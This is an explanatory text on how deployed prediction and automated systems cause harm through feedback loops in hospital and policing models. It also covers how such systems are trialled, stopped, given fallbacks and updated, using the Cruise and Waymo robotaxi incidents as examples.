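A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data from its own use gives the same model again. This sounds reassuring, but a stable model can do a lot of harm. Suppose 10% of a certain type of borrower would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point through higher interest:

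real default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted rate

The first model predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, and 15% do. The bank retrains the model, which then predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With more rounds of retraining, the prediction and the default rate converge to 20%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but half of the defaults happen because of how the bank responds to its predictions.

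Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function has a suitable shape and a small change in the model causes a sufficiently small change in the data. A threshold can break the second condition. Suppose 30% of a group of patients return to hospital without extra care and 15% return with it. The hospital gives extra care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 30%, so everyone in the group gets the care and 15% return. The retrained model predicts 15%, so nobody gets the care and 30% return. The next model then predicts 30% again, and the cycle repeats.

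### Better accuracy, worse survival

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients while its accuracy improves. In its example, a medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model uses the tumour's growth rate to predict survival, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

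In an invented example, half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment and 20% without. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive that long with treatment and 65% without.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, all patients | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 40% | 70% | 55% | 0.65 |
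| Only slow-growing tumours | 20% | 70% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Only fast-growing tumours | 40% | 65% | 52.5% | 0.63 |

With only two groups, the AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing ones. Before the change, these shares were 35 of 55 and 30 of 45, which average 0.65. Afterwards they are 35 of 45 and 40 of 55, which average 0.75. The AUROC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, even though ten more patients in every 100 die. The policy in the last row spares just as many patients the side effects and causes far fewer deaths, but a committee that judged by AUROC would reject it.

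Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in different situations.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
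| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, treatment changes for only one of the two groups, and the AUROC rises if this moves the groups' outcomes further apart. In the first row, high-risk patients start getting a treatment that works, so their risk falls towards that of the others and the AUROC falls. A sepsis alert is closest to this row, so a falling AUROC might be good news. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis score as a possible example, although a low AUROC can also mean that a score works poorly in a new setting.

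They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for every type of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. In the tumour example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of these patients survive under the new policy, so checking calibration reveals the harm even though the AUROC does not.

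Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. This goes a little too far, because patients care about more than the predicted outcome. In their version of the example, radiotherapy does not improve survival for patients with slow-growing tumours. If the centre withdrew it only from those patients, survival and calibration would stay the same, and the patients would avoid the side effects.

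Both results assume that the model has a single yes-or-no input, that doctors follow a threshold strictly, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that either everyone or nobody got the treatment before the model was introduced. Sepsis care doesn't fit the last assumption, since doctors were already treating the patients they were worried about. Ordinary drift can also change the AUROC and calibration. The table therefore gives an operator a reason to investigate, but it cannot prove harm or benefit. Still, in the researchers' simulations, harmful models kept their AUROC or improved it, sometimes by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects, which suggests that the danger is realistic.

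### Patrols follow records, and records follow patrols

Predictions can also change what people record. If police send patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, officers will see and record more crime there, and the new records will lead police to send more patrols.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac simulated this for drug crime in Oakland, California. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a company whose software uses the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where crime will happen. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

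So far this shows only that biased records lead to biased predictions. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and fed the new records back into it. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Critics questioned the estimates of drug use, but HRDAG, the research group where Lum and Isaac worked, points out in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop would develop even if the records were representative at the start. This is correct, but the loop depends on the 20% increase, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured.

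*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn that contains a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day, the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, so the police never learn that the areas are alike. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols.

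The patrols can take a very long time to shift. If the areas start with equal records and the police never discard any, the records must grow more than a billionfold before B gets 90% of patrols, by a rough calculation. The loop is faster if old records drop out, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with two Oakland areas and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing per day. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the busier area, which had only 57% of the crime.

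Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols instead of 57%. This error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, whatever the police do. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of Milwaukee in which minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Ensign and colleagues also found that PredPol's algorithm, which is more complicated than the urn model, still seemed prone to runaway feedback when they included many reported crimes.

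Their correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover. If area A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, the police drop 90% of the discovered crimes in A and 10% of those in B. With equal crime rates, the areas then add records at the same rate:

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9

Another version keeps every record but gives crimes that officers discovered less weight the more often police patrol the area. Both versions must leave residents' reports unchanged, so the police have to record how they learned of each crime. In the simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the true crime rates. But it assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search some residents more often than others, the correction leaves that bias in the data.

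### What happened in Los Angeles

The simulations assume that patrols create records, so they cannot show how strong the loop is in a real city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) has the same limitation. Its simulated patrols in Baltimore were spread fairly evenly on the first day but had concentrated about a year later. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) also notes that arrests are only one of many data sources that current systems use.

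The best field evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses this trial to study arrests. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas, chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. Which of the two chose the areas was decided at random, and the officers did not know which it was. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, based mostly on crimes that victims had reported.

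Arrests in the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but neither total arrests in each division nor the share of Black or Latino people among those arrested rose significantly. The target areas also had more crime on those days. Arrests per reported crime were no higher than on the analysts' days, and in one division they were lower.

Two of the three researchers had founded PredPol, so an outside check is valuable. Isaac compared arrests with each group's population and reported that arrests of Black residents in the target areas rose by 122% in one division and about threefold in another. But he appears to have tested rates per 100,000 residents as if they were arrest counts, which can make a few arrests look like strong evidence. More convincingly, he points out that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, and that many arrests in these divisions were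 for offences such as loitering or drug possession, which the algorithm was not predicting.

The trial could not have detected a slow feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated within each division, so if patrols had gradually distorted the crime records, the distortion would have affected both. The trial therefore weakens the claim that predictive policing immediately changes who gets arrested, but it provides little evidence about a system that learns from arrests for several years.

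It is also unclear whether such systems reduce crime. At the average amount of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could be due to chance. Isaac reports that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant change in property crime. He also cites a study which found that a Chicago list of people thought likely to be involved in violence had no measurable effect on homicides.

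### Four ways to measure the effect

Four methods give better evidence than a cheap before-and-after comparison, such as the Polish colonoscopy study.

**Randomised introduction.** Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen doctors or nurses and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. If a hospital randomises individual patients instead, a nurse who has learned from the alerts may start to treat her other patients differently too. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 55% to 45%, a hospital needs about 390 patients per group if it randomises them individually. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02 between patients on the same ward, it needs about 770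 per group, or 16 wards. Detecting a change of 2 percentage points instead of 10 would take about 25 times as many patients.

The software can calculate a score for every patient but hide it for a small random group, who receive the usual care. This can continue for as long as the system is in use. The developer can also use this group's records for retraining, because the alerts haven't influenced them. The drawback is that a small group gives imprecise estimates. If a hospital with 20,000 stays a year hides the scores for 5% of them, and 7% of stays involve sepsis, the group will include about 70 sepsis patients a year. If 15% of them die, the estimated death rate will be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

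**Staggered roll-out.** Every ward gets the system, but in random order. If two of 12 wards start each month, six have the score in the third month and six do not. Managers often find this easier to accept because no ward is left out permanently. Infections vary with the season, so analysts have to compare wards within the same month. The comparison ends when the last ward starts, so a six-month roll-out would not reveal a feedback loop that takes a year to develop. Longer intervals between starts help, but the last wards then wait longer for a system that may work.

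**Independently recorded outcomes.** A hospital can count deaths as well as sepsis diagnoses, because its alerts can influence the diagnoses. A police force can ask residents whether they have been victims of crime. Isaac cites American research in which victims had reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to the police. Such surveys are expensive, and a national one has too few respondents to describe individual streets. Lum and Isaac had this problem when estimating drug use in Oakland, so they combined a national health survey with a computer-generated population of the city. Independent records do not show on their own what caused a change, so they work best with one of the other methods.

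A good test for a feedback loop in predictive policing would randomise whole districts for a year or more, train a separate model on each district's records, and measure crime by surveying residents. The Los Angeles trial was cheaper because it could use the same three divisions for both kinds of map.

### When withholding a system is wrong

Comparing people with and without a system is ethically acceptable as long as experts don't know whether it helps and everyone still gets the usual care. Once there is good evidence of a substantial benefit and the hospital could provide the system to everyone, it is wrong to withhold it just to get a more precise estimate. A trial should therefore have a rule for stopping early that covers both benefit and harm. Scarcity can make randomisation easier to justify. If a care programme has places for only half of the eligible patients, a lottery among those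 with similar needs doesn't withhold anything the hospital could have given to everyone.

Introducing an untested system to everybody is also risky. In the tumour example, the new policy takes treatment away. A trial that applied it to half the patients would have caused half as many deaths over the same period, and comparing the two halves would have shown that the policy caused them.

Trials are harder in policing because residents cannot opt out of one in their district. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent to ignore accurate crime forecasts for fear of bias. They might be, if acting on the forecasts prevented crime without harming residents, but the trials so far have not established that it does.

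## Stopping, falling back and updating

When monitoring or a trial shows that a narrow system is doing harm, somebody has to stop it, restrict it or repair it. The system won't resist, but switching it off can still be hard for three reasons.

Stopping a system in the middle of a task can be dangerous. A car that loses its driving software at 40 mph still has to steer and brake, and an infusion pump that stops halfway through a dose leaves the patient without the rest of it.

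Staff may no longer be able to do the work by hand, because their skills have faded or there are too few of them. If 300 patients need a five-minute check twice a day, a hospital without its sepsis score has to find 50 hours of nursing time every day.

Other systems may also depend on the output. Suppose a hospital's bed-planning software reads the sepsis score and treats a missing score as zero. If the score is switched off, the software will treat every patient as healthy. Before release, the operator should list every program that reads the output and test what each one does when no output arrives. The *Singapore Consensus* identifies a need for more research on how to isolate a faulty component while keeping critical functions running.

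### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | What speaks for it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain on one case | The rest of the service continues | A check that recognises the case, and a person with time to take it |
| Switch to a simpler controller | It reacts at once, and engineers can verify it | A safe state that it can always reach |
| Hand over to a person | People can use information the system lacks | Enough warning, practice and staff |
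| Restrict where or when the system works | The uses with good evidence continue | A boundary that software can enforce |
| Stop completely | It ends a fault that nobody understands yet | A safe way to stop, and another way to do the work |

The time available rules out some of these options. Handing over to a person works for a loan application, which an officer can take over the next day, but not for a car whose driver is looking away and has half a second to react. Restricting a system's use works best when the fault is limited to a particular place or situation. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car appeared to enter a construction closure. According to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls robotaxis from US highways*, the company then stopped driving on highways in all its markets but continued on surface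 streets.

### The Simplex pattern

Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers get the performance of a complicated controller without having to trust it. The complicated controller runs the machine as long as a simple backup could still take over and keep the machine safe.

1. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
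2. A monitor calculates which states the machine could reach before the backup can act.
3. If the backup could bring the machine to safety from all of those states, the machine carries out the command.
4. If not, a switch gives control to the backup, a simple program that engineers have verified.
5. The backup stays in control until the machine is well inside the safe region. Otherwise control could jump back and forth between the two programs.

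Suppose a shuttle travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup can brake at 5 m/s². Up to 0.4 seconds may pass between one check and the moment the brakes respond to the next. If the shuttle doesn't accelerate in that time, it needs

10 × 0.4 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 4 + 10 = 14 metres

The monitor therefore has to switch while the obstacle is at least 14 metres away. If a designer forgot the delay and set the limit at 10 metres, the shuttle would have only 6 metres to brake and would hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s (14 mph).

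Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the neural network. This is much less work, but it helps only if the monitor's data is independent of the network's. If both use the same camera software, both will miss the same pedestrian. The pattern also requires a safe state. A shuttle can reach one by stopping, which an aircraft in flight can't do. A sepsis score doesn't control any physical movement, so its monitor can only check whether the inputs are valid, and its backup might be a short checklist of vital signs.

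### Cruise's pullover

Many driverless cars have a fallback that brings them to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term only means a stable stop meant to reduce crash risk, and that the remaining risk may be far from minimal. The paper's timeline, based on an investigation that Cruise commissioned, shows how the fallback itself caused harm after a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car on 2 October 2023.

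| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her along |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | Spinning wheels trigger a mode that slows the car down |
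| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after about 20 feet |

The car had already stopped safely, but it moved again after a twentieth of a second, too soon for any remote worker to intervene. Without the wheel spin, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software made the car pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision. Having both responses is reasonable in principle, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but the software relied on a classification that the crash had made unreliable. Koopman argues that the software had recently tracked a pedestrian who had probably been hit, so the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving.

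Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, confirming a repair through ordinary driving would take 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence. Engineers therefore have to recreate the situation, with variations. Cruise reported that a car with its update would have remained stationary in the October crash, but that result covers only one set of circumstances. The company installed the update in its supervised test cars first. It had paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, more than three weeks after the crash and two days after California suspended its permits.

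### Waymo in the power cut

Requiring cars to wait for human permission has its own risks. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. The worker gives advice and does not drive the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in so fast that some cars had to wait for answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not adapted them to its larger fleet.

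SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis and says people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives a figure of almost 1,600, but this is for stops of two minutes or more, so it may count some cars more than once. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Some cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each one separately.

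Waymo's emergency hotline was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one emergency worker waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor says he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately, and that the company complied. A city should be able to stop a fleet without the mayor having to call the company's chief executive.

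Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful because each car could pass its own fallback test by stopping and asking for help, even though the fleet as a whole had no working fallback.

### How many operators are enough?

The average number of busy operators is the number of requests per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes. If 1,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help every four hours, that number is

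1,000 × 30 / 14,400 ≈ 2.1

Five operators look generous. If requests arrive at random, about 93% get an answer at once. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask every five minutes:

1,000 × 30 / 300 = 100

Five operators can answer only ten requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets help once every 100 minutes. In that time, a car drives for 4.5 minutes, waits for 95 minutes and receives help for half a minute, so about 950 cars are standing still at any moment.

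Neither a test on a single car nor a month of normal operation would reveal this, because many cars would not need help at once. An operator should send requests from the whole simulated fleet at the same time and measure both the longest and the average wait. The test should include the hotline and a shortage of staff, and show what a car does if nobody answers within a minute, since it may be able to pull over before a jam forms but not afterwards. The same applies to a hospital, where one ward may cope easily without a sepsis score, but 20 wards without it at once would need the same few specialists.

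Hiring 100 operators for a rare event is expensive, so reducing the number of requests may help more. If each car asks only once every 50 minutes, the requests keep ten operators busy. Waymo chose this approach and began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer checks, but people then catch fewer of the software's mistakes. Outsiders can't judge whether Waymo now has enough staff. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose its ratio of operators to cars, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative couldn't say how many people it had added for sudden peaks.

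Later events exposed other shared weaknesses. In July 2026, Waymos idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Standing still is a stable fallback only while the batteries last. In November, cars got stuck on the city's flooded streets and Waymo paused the service (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). After the power cut, Koopman had said that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). That demand is sensible because an earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block roads and cut the phone connection to remote staff all at once.

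### Updating without breaking something else

A stopped system usually returns with new software, which can bring new faults. Six practices reduce this risk.

1. Keep a version record. It should link every output to the exact model, threshold, input format and surrounding software that produced it.
2. Run a fixed regression set, a collection of cases that every version must handle correctly. The tester should compare versions case by case. If the old sepsis score caught 60 of 100 cases and the new one catches 66, the new one may have gained 14 and lost 8, and those eight patients need a closer look.
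3. Add new tests for the repaired fault. These should include variations of the original incident, because developers may have fitted the repair to that one example.
4. Run the new version in shadow mode, a silent test alongside the old version. This reveals disagreements between the two, but it can't show what would have happened if a car had steered differently.
5. Release in stages, starting with a few wards or cars.
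6. Prepare a rollback, or return to the previous version. The operator has to keep the old software and its settings, and test that it can still read the current data.

The size of a stage determines which faults it can reveal. Suppose each of 1,000 cars drives 150 miles a day and an update causes an average of one failure every 100,000 miles. With 50 cars, it takes 40 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With the full fleet, it takes two days. But if engineers then need a week to find the cause, the full fleet will average about ten more failures during that week, compared with about 0.5 for the 50 cars.

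### Did Waymo's school-bus repair hold?

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. According to Waymo's filing with the federal vehicle safety agency, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, the software sometimes calculated that a car was in a stopped bus's way and moved the car on. A regression set would have caught this only if it included encounters with stopped school buses.

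Waymo released the August version widely in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. On 30 October a safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent repair outside the normal release schedule. Waymo tested it and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first violation. Returning to the version before the August one would have removed the fault sooner, but also undone any improvements in the newer releases.

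The violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district counted 19, including five after Waymo wrote to reassure it about software updates on 5 November. These five are weak evidence against the repair because its staged release began only that day, so some cars may still have had the old software. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the company refused. Stopping during those hours would have protected the children while engineers checked the repair, and Waymo would have lost a few hours of service a day.

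The staged release can't explain a violation on 12 January 2026. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

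The hotfix was meant to stop the software from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for the bus. In January, the person who was supposed to provide the fallback made the mistake. A test for the original cause could therefore pass while cars still drove past school buses. To find out whether a repair has worked, the operator should test for the harmful outcome and include the remote staff in the test.

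On 9 November 2026 the federal agency began investigating whether the recall had been adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the date Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation is cited only if somebody records it. The hotfix may have removed the August fault, but it did not end the violations. If they have now stopped, later changes may be the reason. Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, but even if true, this doesn't show that the repair worked.

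Waymo has had similar trouble with other repairs. In May 2026 it recalled its cars because they might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Engadget reports that one later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 units of its driving software because cars could enter closed freeway construction zones. NHTSA (2026) recorded that the final remedy was still in development. On 20 November the company issued another recall covering closed freeway lanes (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

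### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This is slow for software that a company wants to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes together with the original product. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

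A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For a sepsis score, a plan might allow retraining on a hospital's own records. The new version might have to catch at least as many cases as the old one on a fixed test set, in every age group, without raising more false alarms. The manufacturer can release it under the plan, without a new application, only if it meets these conditions. Extending the score from adults to children would change the intended use and fall outside the plan.

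This arrangement suits routine retraining because the manufacturer has to commit to its tests before it knows the results. It is less useful for urgently repairing a fault nobody foresaw. It also depends on the quality of the tests, since a plan with no test for young patients would let through a version that had become worse for them.

### A drill for switching off

An operator can test a fallback by using it. A hospital might hide its sepsis scores from nurses, first on two wards and later on all wards at once, including at night. The software should keep calculating the scores so that a doctor watching them can step in if a patient is in danger.

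| Question | What to measure | What the drill might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops the system? | Whether somebody on duty has both the authority and the access | Only a manager who is asleep can approve it |
| How long does it take? | Time from the first report to the last output | The emergency line is busy |
| What continues? | Manual checks completed on time, and the behaviour of connected software | Bed planning treats missing scores as zero |
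| What is recorded? | Software version, inputs, outputs, decisions and the time of each | Nobody can tell which patients were affected |

The record should include who knew what and when. According to Koopman, Cruise's remote staff seem to have known almost immediately that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the company's crisis team had to work this out for itself early the next morning.

A slower stop also leaves more work afterwards. If staff need 10 minutes to reach the right person, 15 to get a decision and 5 to switch off a system that produces 100 outputs a minute, they will have another 3,000 outputs to find and check. The drill should therefore continue until somebody has reviewed those outputs, cleared the backlog of manual work and given written approval to switch the system back on.
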